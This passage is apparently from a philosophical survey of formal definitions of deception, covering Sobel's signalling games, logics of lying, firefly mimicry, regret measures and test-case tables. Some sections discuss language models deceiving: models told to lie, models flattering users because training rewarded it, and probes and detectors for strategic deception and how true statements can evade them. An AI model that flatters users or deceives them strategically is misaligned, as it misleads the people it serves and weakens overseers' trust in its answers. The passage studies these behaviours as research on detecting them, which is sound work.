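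The last requirement matters most for Thormann because a g-belief must guide behaviour. Researchers have altered activations that seem to represent a fact and made a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. But they found those activations by a different method from the probes, so the experiment does not show that the patterns the probes detect guide behaviour.

Thormann's best evidence for separate belief-like and desire-like states is a 2024 experiment by Yang, Sun and Buzsaki. They gave models true and false statements and told them either to answer honestly or to lie. All four combinations produced distinguishable activations. When models that were able to lie were told to do so, the patterns for true and false statements swapped in the final layers. When the experimenters replaced these late activations with ones from the honest condition, the models answered honestly.

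This suggests that one state represents whether the statement is true and another affects what the model does about it. But the models were following an instruction to lie, and could have done so without representing anyone who might believe them. The experiment is evidence for something like C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p, but not for an intention about the hearer's belief.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang come closer to testing whether a model represents what its hearer believes. They gave models stories in which a character forms a belief, and trained a probe to identify from the activations both what the character believed and whether that belief was true. If the activation patterns the probe detects are g-beliefs, they are about someone else's beliefs, as strategic deception requires. But they concern a character in a story, not the person reading the model's answer.

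Smith, Chughtai and Nanda noted in 2025 that genuine examples of deception by models are hard to find, because a model may believe its own false output. They also excluded responses that training has merely conditioned, as when a model flatters users because contradicting them earned poor ratings. In 2026 Berger criticised detectors that look for outputs the model represents as false, because they miss deception by true statements. Such a detector would not flag Mary's answer about Valentino's illness.

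Whether flattery is strategic deception depends on the model's internal states. Thormann suggests that a model trained to please its users might acquire the g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant, because this g-belief is useful even though it is false. Its praise of a bad idea would then be an honest mistake. A second model would be attempting strategic deception if it g-believed that the idea was bad and gave the same praise because it g-desired that the user think otherwise.

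Some critics question who the speaker is. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose that a language model plays a role, in which case any beliefs and desires that explain the text may belong to the character and not to the model. Whether a formula for deception is true would then depend on whether the agent *a* is the model or the character.

Thormann proposes an experiment to address the missing combination. Researchers would train a probe to detect when a model represents another agent as acquiring a false belief, and check whether that pattern is active as the model finishes a deceptive answer. They would then suppress the pattern, and if the model became worse at deceiving, this would be evidence that it chooses its answers for their effect on what others believe.

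### Whether the verdict still depends on the speaker

Suppose two sales programs send the same customer a message saying that a flat is renovated. The message is false, but she believes it. The first program has a surveyor's report showing that the flat is unrenovated, but would have sent the message whatever the report showed. The second has only the owner's false statement, and would have sent a different message if it had received the report. On Ward and colleagues' definition, only the first program can have deceived her. Thormann's definition gives the same result if the first program g-believes that the flat is unrenovated and chose the message to mislead her.

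Both definitions are therefore still speaker-relative. They replace disputed facts about the speaker's mind with facts about its decisions or internal states, which someone can investigate. An engineer with a copy of the program can run it again with a different surveyor's report and see whether the message changes. The customer cannot do this, so she still faces the problem Singh raised in 1998. Thormann's definition also requires knowing what the internal states are for, which depends on how someone designed or trained the program. Two programs with identical activations could in principle have different g-beliefs because their histories differ.

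Unlike BIC, neither of the newer definitions guarantees that a liar knows he is lying. An agent may have no record of what it would have done in a game it is not playing, or of why training gave it a certain state. A program could meet all of Thormann's conditions for strategic deception and still report, in accordance with its own g-beliefs, that it had not tried to deceive anyone.

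## Definitions that drop the speaker's intention or beliefs

Ward et al. and Thormann replace the speaker's beliefs and intentions with testable attitudes. Other definitions leave out some of these attitudes, usually starting with intention, which has proved the hardest condition to formalise. Some also drop the speaker's beliefs and describe only what happens to the hearer.

### Keeping the speaker's beliefs

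Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, considers games in which a sender observes something a receiver cannot see and sends the receiver a message. The message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another message would have.

To make this exact, let θ be the true state of affairs, and let μ(· | m) be the probabilities that the receiver gives to the possible states after message m. Then m is deceptive if there is another message n such that

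μ(· | m) = k μ(· | n) + (1 − k) ρ

Here k is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ gives θ zero probability, and the receiver would give θ a nonzero probability after n. The beliefs that m produces are a mixture of the beliefs that n would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth.

Suppose the estate agent knows that the flat is unrenovated. If he says that it is renovated, the customer will give "unrenovated" a probability of 0.2, and if he says nothing, she will give it 0.5. We can take k = 0.4 and let ρ be certainty that the flat is renovated. Since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, the lie is deceptive. But if she would give "unrenovated" 0.9 after hearing the truth, then saying nothing is deceptive too. When there are only two possible states, a message is deceptive exactly when another message would leave her with more accurate beliefs.

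Sobel accepts this consequence. On his definition, it is deceptive to reveal part of the truth when the sender could reveal all of it. The definition covers deception by omission, even when the victim is left merely ignorant, and whether or not the speaker had a duty to speak. It also doesn't require harm, so a doctor can deceive a patient by hiding painful details of a diagnosis to protect him. The receiver can even be a later version of the sender, as with the woman who writes the wrong day in her diary.

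Nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores the message or knows exactly how far to discount it. If every estate agent exaggerates the size of flats and customers correct for this accurately, the exaggerations are lies but not deceptive. Sobel notes that such lies are sometimes called "puffery".

Without an intention condition, Pavel's namesake counts as a deceiver, just as he did under a condition of foresight. His true answer counts as deceptive because the false answer, "To Minsk", would have led Trofim to the truth.

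Sobel's sender always observes the true state, so the game does not cover a speaker who is mistaken about it. To apply the definition to Ibbieta or Steffi, we have to decide whether θ is the actual state or the one the speaker believes is actual. Sobel defines lying by what the sender believes, which suggests that θ should be the believed state. On that reading, Ibbieta deceives the guards because he directs them away from where he thinks Gris is, and Steffi's honest mistake does not deceive Paul.

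A speaker may also be unsure of the facts and of what the hearer thinks. We can allow for both by measuring the misinformation that the speaker expects to cause. If someone gives a statement the probability x, let her surprise on learning that it is true be −ln x, which is 0 when she was certain of it and grows as x gets smaller. A remark s is deceptive if the speaker a expects it to make the hearer more surprised to learn the truth:

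E_a[−ln q(ω | s)] > E_a[−ln q(ω)]

In this formula, ω is the actual state of the world, and q(ω) and q(ω | s) are the probabilities that the hearer assigns to it before and after the remark s. E_a is an average over everything that a thinks possible, with each possibility weighted by how likely a thinks it is.

This gives a graded answer to the bridge case. Suppose Michael expects his assurance to raise Gertrude's probability that the bridge is safe from 0.5 to 0.9. Before he speaks, her surprise is 0.69 whether or not the bridge is safe. Afterwards, it will be 0.11 if the bridge is safe and 2.30 if it is not. If Michael thinks safe and unsafe are equally likely, he expects her surprise to rise to 1.20, so the assurance is deceptive. It stops being deceptive once he thinks the probability that the bridge is safe is at least about 0.73. BIC cannot draw this line, because under its rule Michael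 either believes that the bridge is safe or does not.

A simpler definition would call a remark deceptive if the speaker expects it to move the hearer's opinion away from the speaker's own, but this would include remarks that nobody would call deceptive. For example, the owner of a flat might describe a crack in the wall to a surveyor. She has no idea whether the cause is damp or subsidence, and she expects her description to enable him to tell. She therefore expects his opinion to move away from hers, but she also expects him to be less surprised by the truth.

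This definition depends only on the speaker's opinions, so it describes an attempt to deceive. The estate agent's lie to the carpenter meets it as long as he expects to fool her, whether or not he succeeds. The definition can also exclude a successful deception. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the customer will see through his lie and give "unrenovated" a probability of 0.9, and a 10% chance that she will believe him and give it 0.2. He then expects her surprise to fall from 0.69 to 0.26, so by this definition he has not deceived her even if she does believe him. Meggle's formula has the same fault.

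### The effect of a believed lie

In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues follow Augustine in taking a lie to involve an intention to deceive. They leave this intention out of their models to concentrate on how a lie changes beliefs, but note that they could restore it by adding a second relation for what each agent prefers. Sakama's 2015 dynamic logic belongs to the same family.

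*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) models a lie from one agent to another with a rule for updating a possible-worlds model. When the speaker a announces p, the worlds a considers possible stay the same, but the hearer no longer considers possible any world in which a does not believe p. The announcement is a lie if a believes that p is false when making it (B_a ¬p).

The smallest useful example has two worlds, of which world 2 is the actual one. An estate agent knows whether a flat is renovated, but the customer does not. The agent announces that the flat is renovated.

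| World | Is the flat renovated? | Agent's beliefs point to | Customer's beliefs point to, before | Customer's beliefs point to, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 (actual) | No | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

In world 2 the agent does not believe that the flat is renovated, so the rule removes world 2 from the customer's beliefs. She now believes that the flat is renovated. She also believes that the agent believes it, since he does in world 1, so she takes him to be sincere. His beliefs have not changed.

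A sincere announcement changes the hearer's beliefs in exactly the same way as a lie, and so does what van Ditmarsch calls bluffing, which is announcing p with no opinion about whether p is true. The three kinds of announcement differ only in what the speaker believes beforehand, which is enough to distinguish a lie from a mistake under this rule.

The simpler version by van Ditmarsch and colleagues leaves out even this. The speaker is not one of the agents in the model, and he can't be wrong because his beliefs count as the truth. An announcement of p is a lie if p is false. If we nevertheless put Ibbieta and Steffi in his place, then by this definition Ibbieta tells the truth and Steffi lies.

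The rule breaks down when the hearer already believes the announcement is false. If the carpenter considers only world 2 possible, removing it leaves her with no worlds at all, and she trivially believes everything. Van Ditmarsch considers leaving her beliefs inconsistent, having her ignore the announcement, or having her revise her beliefs to include it. His example of extreme credulity comes from the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a bank clerk's screen shows that a customer has $300. He says he has $800, and she apologises for the error and pays him.

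These logics are better than BIC at modelling a conversation in which each remark changes what the next one means. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3, and each knows only their own number and that the two numbers are one apart. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. Bill lies that he knows hers. Anne works out that this could be true only if he had 1, so she mistakenly announces that she knows his number. Bill can tell from her announcement that she has 2 and not 4, so he now knows her number, as he had falsely claimed.

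The update describes a successful lie, but many successful deceptions are not lies. A credulous hearer believes what the speaker says, while Pavel's double bluff works only if Trofim believes the opposite. The update also does not explain why John would conclude from a true remark about Valentino's illness that Mary had not seen him.

### Signals without minds

Biologists call some animals deceptive even though those animals may not have beliefs or intentions. For example, a female firefly of the genus *Photuris* can imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males she attracts. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that covers such cases. According to Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, his definition says that a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability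 of another one. Such a signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

The requirement that a signal benefit its sender replaces the requirement that the sender intend to deceive. Both requirements exclude accidents. A signal that benefits its sender is not an accident, because natural selection or learning will make it more common. The probabilities can be how often the signal comes from each kind of sender, so they need not represent anyone's beliefs.

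Suppose that a male meets mates and predators equally often, that mates flash with probability 0.8, and that predators flash with probability 0.2. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a flash comes from a mate is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

When a predator flashes, the probability that the sender is a predator falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The flash is misleading and gets the predator a meal, so it is deceptive.

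If the trick works so well that predators also come to flash with probability 0.8, a flash leaves the probability of "mate" at 0.5, the same as before the flash. Since no probability moves in the wrong direction, the flash does not count as deception under this measure, even though four times as many predators now flash and the males they catch still die.

Skyrms's own test gives a different answer if we add a third possibility, that nothing is there. Suppose all three possibilities are equally likely, and only mates and predators flash, at equal rates. A flash then raises the probabilities of "mate" and "predator" from 1/3 to 1/2 each and lowers the probability of "nothing" to 0. When a predator sends the flash, it raises the probability of "mate", which is false, so the signal is misinformation.

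Fallis and Lewis reject Skyrms's test. In their counterexample, a street performer has hidden a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find it empty. Your probabilities change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has gone up, so the test counts the signal as misleading. But you have learned something true, and nobody has misled you. Fallis and Lewis therefore count a signal as misleading only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Skyrms had used his test to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible. Every signal in his example rules out a false state, so on their view none of them is deceptive.

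The probabilities change in the same way for the cups and the fireflies, so the paper's definition implies that the predator's flash does not deceive once it has become common enough. The paper accepts this conclusion, holding that the predator is sneaky but only keeps the male ignorant.

Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, objects that this keeps the definition tidy but loses what we wanted to understand. The predator still flashes because the flash attracts males looking for mates. Predators benefit from flashing only as long as mates flash too, whereas mates would flash even if there were no predators. To capture this asymmetry, Davis turns to a proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, in which a signal gets its meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver have a common interest. In that part the flash means "mate", so a predator's flash is false however many predators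 send it.

Fallis and Lewis had already considered two ways of counting the flash as deceptive. One was to stop requiring that a misleading signal make the probabilities less accurate, but then the empty cup might mislead you. The other was to stop requiring that a deceptive signal mislead, but then keeping someone ignorant would count as deceiving them. They have since changed their minds about cases like the fireflies. *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers their new account of what a signal means, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. Like Davis, they now look at content as well as changes in probability.

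Some comments on Davis's post raise a different difficulty. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west, and asks a witness. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the other third are hostile and point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and she walks the wrong way. But her probability for north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because if the witness is hostile, the object must be in the north.

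Whether this made her less accurate depends on how we measure accuracy. On the logarithmic measure, which uses only the probability of the true state, she has improved. On the Brier measure, which adds up the squared errors for all the states, her error has grown from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis mention both measures and leave the choice open, since none of their own examples depends on it.

Whether a claim counts as misleading can also depend on how we divide up the states. In an example from another comment, 49% of people are good and tell the truth, 49% are evil and tell the truth, and 2% are evil liars. One of the liars claims to be good. If the states are "good" and "evil", the claim is badly misleading, because it lowers the probability of "evil" from 51% to 4%. If "evil liar" is a separate state, the claim doubles the probability of that state, from 2% to 4%.

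The condition that the sender must benefit also has problems. Skyrms compares what the sender gets with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But an uninformative signal would earn her 12, so selection would tend to eliminate the misleading one, and she may have sent it only by accident. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the benefit must explain why the sender uses the signal. They also drop the condition that the receiver must lose, because it excludes white lies and doesn't help explain why the signal occurs.

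Other writers have tried different replacements for intention. Peter Godfrey-Smith counts a use of a signal as deceptive if the signal would be undermined were that use to become more common. A predatory firefly's flash could meet this condition even when it no longer changes the probability of any state, because males would stop responding if still more predators flashed. Fallis and Lewis object that the condition also applies to a signal in one of their games that raises the probability of the true state and lowers the probability of all the others. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that accounts like Skyrms's count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. *Deception as mimicry* treats deception as a kind of mimicry, which makes the firefly a typical case instead of an awkward one.

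The main problem with using benefit to define deception among people is that speakers can benefit from honest mistakes. The estate agent's sincere colleague, whom the owner misled, earns the same commission when the customer believes him. If agents who never check what owners tell them sell more flats, the practice will spread, and the false claims will no longer be accidents in the sense Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis mean. We might well say that an agency that made this its policy deceives its customers, but it is much harder to say that the colleague does.

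### Measuring what the listener loses

In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure designers could use to train artificial agents not to deceive. They model a conversation as a series of decisions by agents who can't see everything that matters. In their example, Sam, who is selling a house, tells Luca about some of its features, and Luca decides whether to sign up for a viewing. The listener starts with some beliefs, updates them after each message using a model of how the speaker behaves, then chooses the action that looks best.

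The degree of deception is the listener's regret, meaning how much worse the listener does by listening:

Regret = Σ_t E[r_L(s, a_t) | b_0] − Σ_t E[r_L(s, a_t) | b_t]

Here s is the true state, a_t is the listener's action at step t, and r_L is the listener's reward. Both sums are averages of what the listener would really get in state s, whatever the listener expects. The first is for acting on the initial beliefs b_0, and the second is for acting on the updated beliefs b_t. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The published formula has the two sums the other way round, which would make harm negative, but the accompanying text calls positive regret deceptive.)

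Suppose Luca's payoff is −4 for a wasted viewing and 0 for staying at home. Luca would have stayed at home, but goes because Sam's description makes an unsuitable house sound suitable. The regret is 0 − (−4) = 4. If Luca had already planned to go because of something a friend said, Sam's description would make no difference and the regret would be zero. Comparing the two courses of action adds a causal condition that O'Neill's formula lacked. It also makes silence neutral as long as the listener reads nothing into it, whereas Sobel may count the same silence as deceptive.

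The reward can be anything the listener cares about. If it is the outcome of the viewing, the formula gives "task regret", and if it is the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, it gives "belief regret". To find out which is closer to what people mean by deception, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate conversations from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten conversations of each of three kinds: a seller bargaining with a house buyer, a nutritionist advising a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. This gave 1,500 ratings in all. They also used regression to combine the two kinds of regret, and had three language models rate the conversations. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings.

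| Measure | House sale | Nutrition | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Combined regret | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LLaMa's ratings | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Google Bard's ratings | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Belief regret matched people's ratings better than task regret did in all three settings, which supports the traditional view that deception is about what the hearer believes. The advantage of the combined measure is weaker evidence, because a regression on two measures always fits the ratings it uses at least as well as a regression on either one. A measure with a correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in people's ratings, and one with a correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14%. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the nutrition ratings were noisy because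 it was unclear how the patient would interpret the advice. The language models date from 2023, so their poor results are weak evidence about current ones.

Task regret also has some odd results. Ibbieta's lie helps the guards catch Gris, so on this measure he counts as altruistic towards them. The estate agent also counts as altruistic if he lies about the renovation and the customer ends up with a flat she likes better than any other she could have bought. Abdulhai and colleagues leave open how to classify cases where a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect the reward.

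Neither kind of regret depends on what the speaker believed. Paul would have gone to the talk if Steffi had said nothing. Instead, he missed it and now has a false belief. Her mistaken report is therefore deceptive by both measures.

### Honest mistakes

Two definitions from 2025, written with artificial systems in mind, avoid attributing beliefs to those systems. Thormann quotes both to argue against extending them to strategic deception. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about some question if it tends to move the addressee away from what she would believe under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. Leonard Dung says a system has a minimal capacity for deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because this serves its goals. Here, saying that a system has goals means only that describing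 it this way helps us explain and predict what it does.

Thormann objects that such definitions do not reliably separate deception from error. In his example, a student's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks that Monday is Tuesday and tells a friend to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday. He would not have believed this if he had seen the right date, which satisfies Tarsney's definition. His false belief also serves her goal of not being mocked, which seems to satisfy Dung's. But she believed what she told him, and most people would say that she made a mistake.

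Someone defending Dung could reply that the student showed him the phone because she wanted him to believe her, not because the belief was false. She would have done the same if it had really been Tuesday. But many liars are in the same position. The dishonest estate agent who says that every flat is renovated would be glad if it were true. If the definition required that the belief serve the speaker's goal because it is false, it would count neither the agent nor the student as deceiving.

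Thormann gives a parallel case for language models. There is no seahorse emoji, but people in several internet forums claim that there is. Suppose a model trained on these discussions represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to one of the forums as support. The answer is deceptive under Tarsney's definition. It is also deceptive under Dung's if the model has the goal of getting good ratings from users and convincing them with sources helps it achieve that goal. Thormann thinks the model has made the same kind of mistake as the student.

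He adds that researchers who study deception by language models usually want to exclude such cases. Jones and Bergen, for instance, distinguish a model's incidental falsehoods from deception that it uses selectively, when there is an incentive. Behavioural definitions can also cover reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead. That is a fault if we want to describe strategy, but a biologist may want the definition to include reflexes.

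Tarsney defines deceptive statements, and Dung adds further dimensions, such as skill and awareness of the situation, for comparing systems that meet the minimal definition. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, whether it deceives depends more on those beliefs than on whether its behaviour serves its goals. Neither was trying to define strategic deception, so the objection applies only to someone who wants to use either definition for more than its original purpose.

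Tarsney replies that harm to the hearer is what matters. If a system can persuade people to buy a harmful product or vote for an authoritarian politician, it is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees about the danger but argues that his own definition better identifies the dangerous systems. A system that tracks what its listeners believe can adjust its behaviour to each of them, so it is more likely to succeed than one that produces falsehoods by reflex or accident.

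Tarsney has a good case from the point of view of someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, who loses as much by a mistake as by a lie. But even someone who cares only about harm needs to distinguish mistakes from lies to prevent it. Giving the sincere estate agent the surveyor's report will stop him telling customers that the flat is renovated, but it won't stop the dishonest agent, who has already read it. Harm is also a poor guide to deception, because a seller can talk a buyer into a harmful purchase using only true statements that the buyer understands correctly.

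### The definitions and the test cases

We apply these definitions to the seven test cases, and also to Pavel's namesake and the sincere colleague. In Sobel's definition ("better message available"), θ is the state the speaker believes is actual, and μ describes the hearer's actual beliefs. For Fallis and Lewis's view that a deceptive signal misleads and benefits its sender, and for Dung's definition, we assume that everyone except Steffi and the namesake profits from the hearer's false belief. "Believed lie" means an untruthful announcement that the hearer accepts under van Ditmarsch's rule, where a carpenter ignores what she knows to be false.

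| Case | Better message available | Expected misinformation | Believed lie | Misleading signal that benefits the sender | Belief regret | Tarsney | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Steffi's mistaken report | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| The bridge | no verdict | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pavel's double bluff, if it works | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
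| Mary's answer, if it works | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The eavesdropping agents, if the trick works | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The carpenter | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Pavel's namesake | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| The sincere colleague | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Sobel's definition can't be used to classify the bridge case because Michael has no opinion for θ to represent. Tarsney's definition doesn't cover the F.B.I. agents because it refers only to the addressee, but it could easily be changed to include them.

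Of the seven test cases, only Steffi's report and the bridge are in dispute. Belief regret, Dung's definition and the signalling account classify the other five correctly without referring to the speaker's beliefs. But they also count the sincere colleague as a deceiver. Chisholm and Feehan would accept this result, but the signalling account and Dung's definition are supposed to exclude mistakes, and they exclude only those that bring no benefit.

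By contrast, Sobel's definition correctly excludes the colleague but wrongly counts The Wall as deception. Requiring the hearer's belief to be false would fix that error, but the definition would still wrongly count Pavel's namesake as a deceiver, along with an estate agent who says nothing while a customer goes on believing what a friend told her.

A definition that combines the two approaches does better. It requires that the hearer's belief is false, that the speaker does not share it, that the speaker caused it, and that the speaker's benefit from such beliefs explains the behaviour. The second condition rules out the colleague, the third the silent estate agent, and the fourth the namesake, without mentioning intention. But unlike the traditional definition, the combined one counts the agent who mentions the new kitchen and doesn't mind what the customer concludes as deceiving, if remarks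 like that are how he sells flats. It also misses people who deceive others to their own disadvantage. Fallis and Lewis concede that a theory based on costs and benefits may not cover intentional deception from which the deceiver gains nothing.
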